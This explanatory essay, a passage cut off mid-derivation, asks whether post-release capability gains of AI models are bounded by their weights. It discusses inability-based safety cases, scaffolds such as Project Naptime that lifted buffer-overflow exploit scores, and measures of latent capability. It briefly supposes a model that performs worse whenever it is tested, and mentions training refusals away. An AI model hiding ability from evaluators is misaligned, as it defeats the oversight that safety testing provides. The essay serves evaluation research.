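# Whether capability gains after a model's release are bounded by its weights

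## The dispute and why inability claims depend on it

A post-release gain is an increase in what people can achieve with an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its developer releases it. Such gains are common because users find better instructions, connect the model to other software or let it try a problem many times. A model that failed a test at release may pass it months later. Researchers disagree about how large these gains can become. On the bounded view, they only bring out ability the model already acquired in training, so they must level off near a ceiling that a careful tester can measure. On the unbounded view, tools, search and the combination of many small steps create new capability, with no fixed limit. The disagreement matters most to anyone arguing that a model is safe to release because it cannot do something dangerous.

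### What stays fixed at release

A model's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A computer combines the tokens of a text with the weights in a long series of arithmetic operations to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A sampling routine randomly draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the calculation repeats. The same weights and text give the same probabilities, apart from rounding errors, but the answer can differ because the draw is random.

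A release fixes the weights of one version and very little else. Below, "model" means the weights alone, and "system" means the weights plus the surrounding program, tools, data and computing budget. Users can change every other part of the system, and often the weights too.

There are five main ways to get more from a released model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such techniques under slightly different headings in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and expressed the benefits in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique raises a model trained with compute C to a score that an unaided model would need training compute C′ to reach, the gain is C′/C.

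- Prompting changes the text that goes in. Asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks.
- Repeated sampling draws many answers and picks one. The picking often falls to a verifier, meaning anything that checks a candidate answer. On one mathematics benchmark a model with 6 billion weights, plus a verifier ranking 100 candidate solutions, beat a model with 175 billion weights and no verifier. Generating and ranking the 100 candidates took about 200 times the computing that the same small model needs for a single answer.
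- Tools let the model call other software. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion weights with access to a calculator and a search engine among other things, outscored the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions.
- A scaffold is the program around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tool calls and repeated attempts. One such program, LATS, was worth more than a tenfold increase on a programming benchmark, at roughly 80 times the running cost.
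- Further training, or fine-tuning, adjusts the weights on new data. After extra training on carefully cleaned scientific papers, a version of Google's PaLM with 8 billion weights beat the 540-billion-weight original on a hard mathematics benchmark.

Davidson and colleagues took these rough figures from papers by other researchers, who had reasons to choose flattering benchmarks. Davidson's team has little confidence in any single estimate. The low cost of the improvements is more certain. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, so many more people can afford these improvements than can afford to build a model.

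*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, but developers do much of that work themselves before anyone outside sees the model. The dispute concerns only the gains left for others to find after release.

### What an inability claim has to survive

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes several grounds for such an argument. A developer can point to safeguards that stop the system from doing harm, or argue that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. The simplest ground is inability, meaning that the system is not capable of the harmful act even with every safeguard removed. Developers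 at the time relied largely on inability, whether or not they spelled it out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case in which the developer breaks the inability claim down into capability red lines and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them.

Getting from a test score to an inability claim takes several steps. In the template of Goemans and colleagues, the developer first names a route to harm, such as a system that lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as exercises in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system, and works out what score would correspond to an apprentice's skill. If the model scores below that level, the result supports the claim only if elicitation was adequate. Elicitation is any procedure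 meant to bring out the best performance a given model can reach on a task. If the testers did it badly, the score is too low and the argument fails.

Later gains threaten the argument in the same way, only after the decision to release. Let *s* be the measured score, *g* the largest gain anyone achieves while the model is in use, and *T* the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The inability claim stays true only if

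*s* + *g* < *T*.

The sum is schematic, since a test score is only a proxy for a real ability, but it shows the problem developers face at release. They know *s* and have an estimate of *T*, but they must guess *g*. The usual solution is a safety margin, a required distance between *s* and *T*. Davidson and colleagues recommend one and cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed at a success rate of only 10% and treated its threshold as met once a model passed half the tasks. If a model's weights are openly published, the margin has to remain large enough indefinitely, because nobody can recall the copies.

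If *g* has a limit that testers can find, a margin of that size is enough. If it has no limit, someone will eventually exceed any margin, and testers can only guess when. Sometimes a developer cannot claim inability even at the start. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing for release.

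### The jump on CyberSecEval 2

A case from 2024 provides numbers for *g*. That April, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta that included buffer-overflow tasks. In these tasks, a short program copies the user's input into a block of memory too small for it, so an input of the right length spills over and changes a neighbouring value. A model earned 0.5 for changing the value at all and 1.0 for setting it within a required range. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, averaged 0.05. Across all their exploitation tests, Bhatt and colleagues judged that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

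Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, objected to the way the test put its questions. The original prompt handed the model a whole source file and demanded a bare answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning allowed. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the target program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. Software then checked automatically whether the attempt had worked. They also reran the original prompt for comparison. These are the buffer-overflow scores:

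| Set-up | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

Later writers often treat these scores as shares of tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), for example, write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities at first and 71% under Naptime. This is imprecise because the scores are averages that include half credit. A score of 0.05 could mean half credit on a tenth of the tasks and full credit on none. When Glazunov and Brand repeatedly ran the original prompt, every success earned only half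 credit.

GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from near the bottom of the scale to the top without any change of model. The jump did not overturn the broader judgement of Bhatt and colleagues. Glazunov and Brand agreed that the tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to working security researchers, since a real target does not come with a guaranteed bug in a hundred lines of code. GPT-4 Turbo is also long superseded, so its scores do not show what current models can do.

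A defender of the bounded view will say that the ability was there all along and that a bad test hid it. Glazunov and Brand lean this way when they write that tests without room for iteration cannot reflect a model's true capability level. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results also seem to support this view. Given the same scaffold, this weaker model gained almost nothing (0.19 to 0.21 at 20 attempts), as one would expect if the scaffold can only draw on what the weights hold. But the comparison is less clean than it looks, because the test still missed much of the models' ability even though it was built to bring out more of it. Neither prompt told the model that it needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to 0.72 at 20 attempts, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in a similar way.

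Someone on the unbounded side starts from the debugger. It reports what is in memory while the target program runs, the Python interpreter does exact arithmetic, and the checker throws out failed attempts. None of that is in the weights. On this reading the model scored 0.02 and the system scored 1.00, and 1.00 was merely the end of the scale. A harder set of tests, which asked models to crash a program, had more room at the top. There the original prompt, even with a better crash detector, seemed to level off by about 20 attempts. With Naptime, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.60 at 20 attempts to 0.68 at 40, and reached 0.76 at 20 attempts when each could run to 32 steps. (Some of these tests had an easier solution than their designers intended, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

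### The two views as premises

The bounded view comes to this:

1. Training fixes the weights, and release does not change them.
2. Elicitation adds nothing to the weights. It only affects how much of their ability shows.
3. Testers who elicit well can measure the most that the weights allow, or come close to it.
4. Therefore post-release gains level off near a known level.

Further training is a problem for the claim that a model's weights bound its later gains, because it changes the weights. Defenders of the claim also have to argue that a small amount of further training mostly uncovers latent capability, which is an ability that a model does not show by default but shows after a small intervention.

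Some evidence fits this picture. In March 2024 METR, a testing group, ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required a model to act over many steps. With a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30%. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts, better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate was then 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. METR took this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to get from a model already well trained to act, but it called the results inconclusive and expected substantial room for improvement to remain. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a scaffold mainly recovers competence that a model fails to use, and can spoil answers the model would have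 got right when there is little left to recover.

The unbounded view has different premises:

1. People act with systems, and the weights are only one part of a system.
2. Tools and outside data supply information and computation that the weights lack.
3. Scaffolds can join many steps, each within the model's reach, into a task that no single step could accomplish, and a verifier lets search continue until something works.
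4. Nothing fixes in advance the number of steps, the quality of the tools or the skill of those who build them.
5. Therefore post-release gains have no fixed limit, and a score measured at release is only a floor.

Davidson and colleagues supplied most of this side's early numbers but did not adopt its conclusion. They expected cheap improvements to keep coming and pointed to several that built on earlier ones. They also suspected diminishing returns when people combine techniques on the same task, and they left open whether the total gain has a limit.

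### Three questions inside the dispute

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "is there a limit?" can mean three things. The first is whether a limit exists at all for given weights and given ways of using them. The second is whether anyone with a realistic amount of money, time and computing would reach it. The third is whether a developer can measure it before release.

The original CyberSecEval 2 prompt shows how much a bound on one way of using a model can understate what the model can do. Every success that Glazunov and Brand saw with this prompt earned half credit, so they expected repeated sampling to level off at around 0.50. After the 20 attempts they allowed, GPT-4 Turbo had reached only 0.20 and was still improving. Even an exact measurement of the bound would have underestimated the model, which scored 1.00 once it had tools.

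These differences have practical consequences for a safety case. A bound on capability gains does not prevent harm if it lies above the danger threshold. If there is no bound, but gains come so slowly that no likely attacker could pay for enough of them, an inability claim might still hold against that attacker. If a bound is low enough to prevent dangerous capabilities but becomes apparent only after years of public use, the developer's inability claim is true, but the developer cannot know that at release.

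The dispute is sharpest over measurement. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that the whole point of such tests is to put an upper bound on what a model can do. Both remarks are fair, because a developer who claims inability needs an upper bound, but the test gives only a score under one set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the narrower point that a capability claim is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the result.

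## What it means for weights to contain a capability

People who hold the bounded view assume that a model's abilities are already in its weights at release. The weights are a long list of numbers, and nobody can look up an ability in them. Saying that the weights contain an ability means that some way of using them produces the right behaviour, and researchers disagree about which ways should count.

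Two cases are hard to classify under any definition of what it means for weights to contain a capability. One is a model that fails a chemistry exam but passes once someone pastes the course textbook into its prompt. The other is a model that answers a hard question correctly about once in a billion attempts.

### Strict support

The simplest definition counts everything the model could possibly write. In mathematics, the support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. A language model first calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

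*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The exponential of any number is positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is never zero either. The support therefore contains every text short enough for the model to process, including working and broken exploits for any program and a proof of every theorem that has a short enough proof.

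Under strict support, a model contains a capability if it gives the right answer any probability above zero. SmolLM3, a small open model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If an untrained model with that vocabulary gave each token the same probability, it would produce a particular 100-token answer about once in 10⁵¹¹ attempts. That is more than zero, so by this definition an untrained model contains everything that a trained one does. The definition does imply a ceiling on capability gains, but the ceiling excludes nothing. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call strict support "too weak for capability analysis".

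Many sampling routines discard the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible to generate. But that limit comes from the routine, which anyone who runs the model on their own computer can change.

### Accessible support

Li and Liu instead propose accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They describe it as a landscape in which behaviours in a basin appear under ordinary sampling, while those in a tail are rare but appear in a large enough sample. Behaviours behind barriers require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in a long proof or a task with many tool calls. Li and Liu use these distinctions mainly to judge whether further training has made accessible behaviours more frequent or made new ones accessible.

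The once-in-a-billion model shows how much depends on the budget. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds is one in a billion, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% after a million attempts, 63% after a billion and 95% after three billion. At a hundredth of a cent per attempt, a billion attempts cost $100,000, which is too much for a hobbyist but a negligible expense for a government.

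Finding a correct answer by sampling also requires a way to recognise it. If a model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, and a verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in a million, then a billion attempts produce, on average, one correct answer and about a thousand wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This is why Li and Liu define accessible support relative to an evaluation signal as well as a model, a decoding method and a computing budget.

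A low success rate can also reflect either luck or ability. A program that guesses a nine-digit access code at random succeeds once in a billion attempts and has no information about the code. A model that produces one particular 100-token proof at the same rate is far better than chance, since choosing tokens at random would succeed about once in 10⁵¹¹ attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) tries to separate luck from ability with two cut-offs on the probability of success. Below a tiny value ε, the task counts as impossible for the model. Above a larger value δ, which lucky guesses don't reach, the model can solve it reliably. The cut-offs are reasonable, but someone has to choose them, and a tester worried about well-funded attackers would choose a much smaller ε than one worried about pranksters.

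The textbook case is harder to classify. Li and Liu treat new information as one of the things that can extend a model's reach, so on their account the book has probably added something. Yet the weights already determined how the model would respond to the exam questions given this book or any other. The answer depends on whether the budget includes documents a user may paste in, and anyone who relies on accessible support needs to state whether it does, along with the number of samples.

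Li and Liu present their notion as a diagnostic concept with no single way to estimate it. It shows what a capability claim leaves unspecified but does not provide a numerical measure.

### Task complexity and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Another approach is to measure how much someone must add to the weights before the behaviour appears. It grew out of an argument about the two stages of training. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training), then train it on smaller, more selective data to follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. They had turned a pre-trained model into a strong instruction-follower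 with only 1,000 examples. Others got similar results by changing under 1% of the weights, or by writing a good prompt without changing the weights at all.

Critics have found evidence against the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Lambert, found that performance on many tasks kept improving long after the first few examples, which should not happen if the model already had the knowledge. Chen and colleagues retrained only a model's output layer, the last step before the token scores. This did not produce good mathematical reasoning, so they concluded that reasoning takes more than superficial knowledge.

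Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides were using undefined words. Their own definitions start from a task T, which consists of a range of questions, the probability of each question, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score:

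C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to cope with ordinary language as well as arithmetic. The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights θ. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

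I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If, hypothetically, the shortest program for a task were a gigabyte long without the model and a kilobyte long with it, the weights would hold nearly a gigabyte of information about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, with a pre-trained model available, a short program is enough to perform many complex tasks of practical interest.

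Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that C(T_δ) is at most C(T_δ | θ) plus the length of the shortest description of the weights and a small constant. So a 6-gigabyte model cannot contain much more than 6 gigabytes of information about any task. This seems to support the bounded view only as a claim about what the weights contribute. The added program can be any length and can bring in knowledge of its own, so under the same definitions the weights do not cap the score.

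Task complexity is a better measure than accessible support in the textbook case because it counts the book's length as part of the added program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use the model itself to compress any text in the program, so passages that the model predicts well take up very little space. Task complexity would therefore attribute most of the capability to the weights if the model could already predict the book almost perfectly, and to the book if the model predicted it poorly.

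### How much SmolLM3 and Olmo3 needed

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), English-to-French translation, and following instructions that software can check, such as "do not use commas" (the IFEval benchmark).

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in several ways. Some contained a prompt with a few worked examples, some contained compressed training examples that the program unpacked and used to fine-tune the model before it answered, and some contained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. For each program length, they kept the program with the best score. Prompts did best at the shortest lengths, training examples in the middle and adapters at the longest.

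Some of the programs were very short. Without adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A 545-byte program brought the largest Olmo3 to 72.2%, and roughly half or more of those bytes were the script's fixed code. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of a single photograph in a standard image collection, brought the same model to 78.4%. In translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

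Other results needed much larger programs, and the best scores on IFEval took about 1.25 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues still count this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because pre-training used terabytes of data. But a megabyte holds about a million characters of plain text, enough for a fair-sized chemistry textbook. An addition can therefore be small compared with the pre-training data and still be large enough to teach someone a subject.

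They then compared checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different stages of training. The best programs they could find for an Olmo3 with 7 billion random weights solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems. Pre-training raised this to 67.6%. But reaching the top score could take a very long program. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only when programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. At 16 bits per weight, a full copy of SmolLM3 takes up about 6 gigabytes, so a program that long could hold a complete new set of weights, which makes its score weak evidence about what the original weights contained.

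For post-trained checkpoints, however, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference. SmolLM3's best score also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. This may be partly because the developers of both models included training problems for these two benchmarks in their post-training data.

Most people use post-trained models, so the flat curves favour the bounded view. Once a developer has trained a model for a task, outsiders can bring out little more capability. The picture is less clear for tasks that developers avoid. A released model may have had no training in making weapons, for instance, so its curve for that task could look more like a pre-trained checkpoint's, with large gains still available to someone who adds a few megabytes.

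These results partly resolve the dispute with the critics. Raghavendra et al. and Lambert were right that a few examples do not bring performance to its maximum, but they can still raise it to a fairly high level. Both findings fit on one curve of score against program length. Chen et al.'s method was a poor way to find short programs, since retraining the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. Vergara-Browne et al. decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, because they see no principled cutoff.

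### What program length leaves out

The programs run in Python, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not count the length of any software library that a program calls. They acknowledge that someone could cheat by hiding an entire solution in a library, and they avoided doing so. This way of separating model from tool is a convention, and it does little harm for their three tasks. It would matter a great deal in computer security, where debuggers and attack tools also come as libraries. A ten-line program that combines a model with a powerful toolkit would count as very short, and no one could tell from its length whether the skill came from the weights or the toolkit. They prove that switching to a different machine changes every length by no more than a fixed constant, but that constant can be as large as the libraries involved, which is far more than 545 bytes.

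The lengths also leave out the effort of finding the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained adapters on 395,000 mathematics examples. For IFEval they had no training set, so they asked a post-trained version of Olmo3 to write answers and kept 37,000 correct ones. Only the finished adapter counts towards the program's length. An attacker without such data might never find the program, but once anyone has found it, others can quickly copy a 151-kilobyte file. Program length is therefore a better guide to how easily a post-release gain spreads than to how soon someone discovers it.

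Program length also leaves out the computation needed to run the program, which is a problem for the model that succeeds once in a billion attempts. A number between one and a billion takes about 30 bits to write down, so a program can store which attempt succeeded in 30 bits. Spelling out a 100-token answer without a model takes about 1,700 bits. For a single question, it is sensible to credit the weights with the difference. But a task usually has many questions, and a program with a built-in verifier can keep sampling until an answer passes, so it is short whether it needs a billion attempts or 10⁵⁰⁰.

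Such a program does not need a model, because it can go through every possible text in order until the verifier accepts one. So wherever a short verifier exists, as with formal proofs, C(T_δ) is already small and the model can contain almost no information about the task, even if it cuts the search from longer than the age of the universe to an afternoon. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but it follows from their definition. It also weakens their proposal that publishing the weights does not make a dangerous task easier if I(T_δ; θ) is low. That is true by their definition of length, but the weights could still greatly reduce the computing an attacker has to pay for.

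The most serious limit for a safety case is that these experiments can show that an ability is present but never that it is absent. Task complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can work it out for every task, so experimenters can only report the shortest program they have found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that shorter ones may exist, so their measurements are upper bounds on C(T_δ | θ). They do not state the limit on proving absence this way, but one can infer it from their point. A short program that works proves that the model was close to the ability, but a failed search does not rule out that such a program exists. To show that I(T_δ; θ) is low, a developer would need a lower bound on C(T_δ | θ), which the experiments cannot supply.

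### Excess description length

When a model's score jumps after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the two in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* by measuring how much the model absorbs from its training examples.

They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model and agree on exactly how to train it. Both have the same set of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so an expected answer takes fewer bits than a surprising one. After each answer, both train their copies on it. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without her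 sending him the weights.

Some of what Alice sent has improved the model's predictions on new questions, and the rest has not. To separate them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what it would cost to send the same number of new answers with the finished model:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − *n* · L_test(θ*)

Here the sum runs over the *n* training examples. The term ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the code length needed to send yᵢ, the answer to question xᵢ, using the model trained on the earlier examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average code length per new answer.

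As an example with invented numbers, suppose Alice sends the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Each answer takes 1 bit while a model is guessing and 0.1 bits once it has learned the task. If one model learns the task after 5 examples, Alice sends 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits leaves an excess description length of 4.5 bits. If another model needs 60 examples, Alice sends 60 + 4 = 64 bits, and the excess is 54 bits. Both models start by guessing and end up equally good, so a simple before-and-after test could not distinguish them. The first model's small excess suggests that it already had most of the ability.

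A few examples can be enough to bring out a capability because they show the model which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies. A model that can add may still need one example to learn which kind of reply the tester wants.

According to Donoway and colleagues, when training brings out an existing ability, the excess per example falls steadily as the training set grows, but when training teaches a new ability, the excess per example can rise at first because the model must collect several pieces of knowledge before it can combine them. They preview experiments that support this in Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models. In one, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation reduced the information it then needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100.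 With randomly shuffled answers, the excess was close to zero, as it should be when there is nothing general to learn.

Excess description length is the most useful measure for judging the once-in-a-billion model. At first, a correct answer takes about 30 bits to send. If the number of bits needed for answers to new questions drops sharply after three or four examples, the ability was latent, and someone with very little data could bring it out. If new answers still take 30 bits each after long training, the excess is near zero, and the rare successes begin to look like luck. But the model may still have the ability, because the result would be the same if the training method had failed to bring it out. Donoway and colleagues stress that excess description length depends on the training method, so a null result shows only that the methods tried did not bring out the ability.

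The measure does not cover the textbook. Reading a prompt does not change the weights, and Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on questions with known answers.

People can also change a model's behaviour while it runs without changing its weights. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal calculations of the pre-trained and post-trained versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. They translated the typical difference for a pre-trained Qwen3 with 14 billion weights and added it to the larger model's calculations as it ran. The larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics exam questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for its post-trained version.

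Balasubramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability was dormant in the larger model. They define a capability as latent if prompting or this kind of steering can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By that definition, a skill that appears after five training examples was absent, whereas Donoway and colleagues would call it latent. The steering also used information from a second, post-trained model, and that information would add to the length of the program under task complexity.

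### Success if it tried

Philosophers have long disagreed about abilities. On the conditional analysis, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes this as the most prominent account of its kind. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt it to AI by proposing that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks and take no position on whether a language model is an agent.

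This definition explains why a failed test can be poor evidence that a model lacks a capability. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored low before Glazunov and Brand told it to exploit a vulnerability. Their earlier prompt had not got the model to try, in the relevant sense, so the score did not show what it could do.

Some standard objections to the conditional analysis have close parallels in AI testing. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological horror of red sweets, who would take one if he chose to but can never bring himself to choose it. The analysis counts him as able to take a sweet, but most people would say he is not. It similarly counts a model that always refuses to help with weapons as able to help, which is the more useful answer in a safety case because an attacker may be able to train the refusal away. A good golfer who misses an easy putt presents the opposite problem,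 since she tried and failed but still has the ability. A single failed run is likewise weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

Philosophers have found a similar problem with the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone struck it. A safety filter, or a prompt that forbids reasoning, can hide a model's ability in a similar way. In another example, a glass turns to steel whenever someone is about to strike it. A comparable model would become worse at a task whenever a test began, so no number of ordinary tests would reveal what it could do the rest of the time.

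Harding and Sharadin also set a boundary for the model, which they identify with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the sampling routine, the scaffold and even the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the tokenizer as part of the weights. This choice matters little for a tokenizer, but for a scaffold with a debugger it can decide whether a capability belongs to the model.

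The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal make-up and so are always shared by exact duplicates, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Two copies of the chemistry model, one with the textbook and one without, have the same narrow ability to answer questions when the book is at hand, but only the copy with the book has the wide ability to pass the exam. Attackers can get the books on most dangerous subjects, so testing a model without them would measure the wrong ability.

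Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one only in the thin sense that it happened, because they had no control over the result. The philosopher Romy Jaster holds that an ability requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations. On this account, a model that finds the answer once in a billion attempts lacks the capability. But if someone adds an accurate verifier and runs three billion attempts, the resulting system finds the answer 95% of the time, so the system has a capability that the model lacks.

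Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware by using it, and they note that the second may be true even if the first is false. A safety case has to rule out the second, so it is not enough to claim that the model cannot create malware by itself.

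## Whether further training reveals ability or creates it

The bounded view assumes that further training mostly uncovers abilities a model already has. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, software checks the final answers, and the training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The training includes no worked solutions, so any new ability must come from the model's own attempts.

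Researchers look for new ability by comparing the trained model with its base model, the version before that training. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model answers correctly at least once in *k* sampled attempts. The base model should catch up as *k* grows if training only made correct answers more frequent, but it should keep failing at certain problems if training created the ability to solve them.

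### Base models catch up with enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, along with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The six sets of problems ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, and *k* went up to 128 on some and 1,024 on others.

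The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, two trained models known for their strong results on it started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually lost the lead. Results on programming and image questions showed the same pattern.

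Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model does not always score higher. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, models trained with each of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried scored 96.4% to 97.4% at *k* = 256, compared with 96.2% for the base model. That is a difference of one to six problems, and the lead had disappeared by training step 450.

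Totals don't show which problems each model solved, so Yue and colleagues also compared the models problem by problem. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled version was clearly ahead at every *k*. A model of that size could therefore have more mathematical ability than the base model had, but reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts had not produced it.

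Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, while building the harder benchmark *MATH-Beyond* (2025), that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 when given 1,024 attempts per problem. This supports the idea that further training mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has, but it also means that the two most popular tests leave almost no unsolved problems with which to detect a new ability.

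Even if the bound holds, it may be too loose to be reassuring. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of the held-out problems in one attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. Training raised its single-attempt score to 28.3%, less than a third of the way from 10.2% to 69.1%. A tester who measured 10.2% and assumed that training creates no new ability would still have to allow for a later gain of up to 59 points.

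### Why reward amplifies answers the model already gives

Many training methods reward correct answers but penalise the model for moving away from its base. Let p₀(y|x) be the base model's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x*, let q(y|x) be the trained model's probability, and let R(x,y) be the reward. Training then looks for the *q* that maximises

E_q[R] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q/p₀) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. As Li and Liu show, the best possible *q* is

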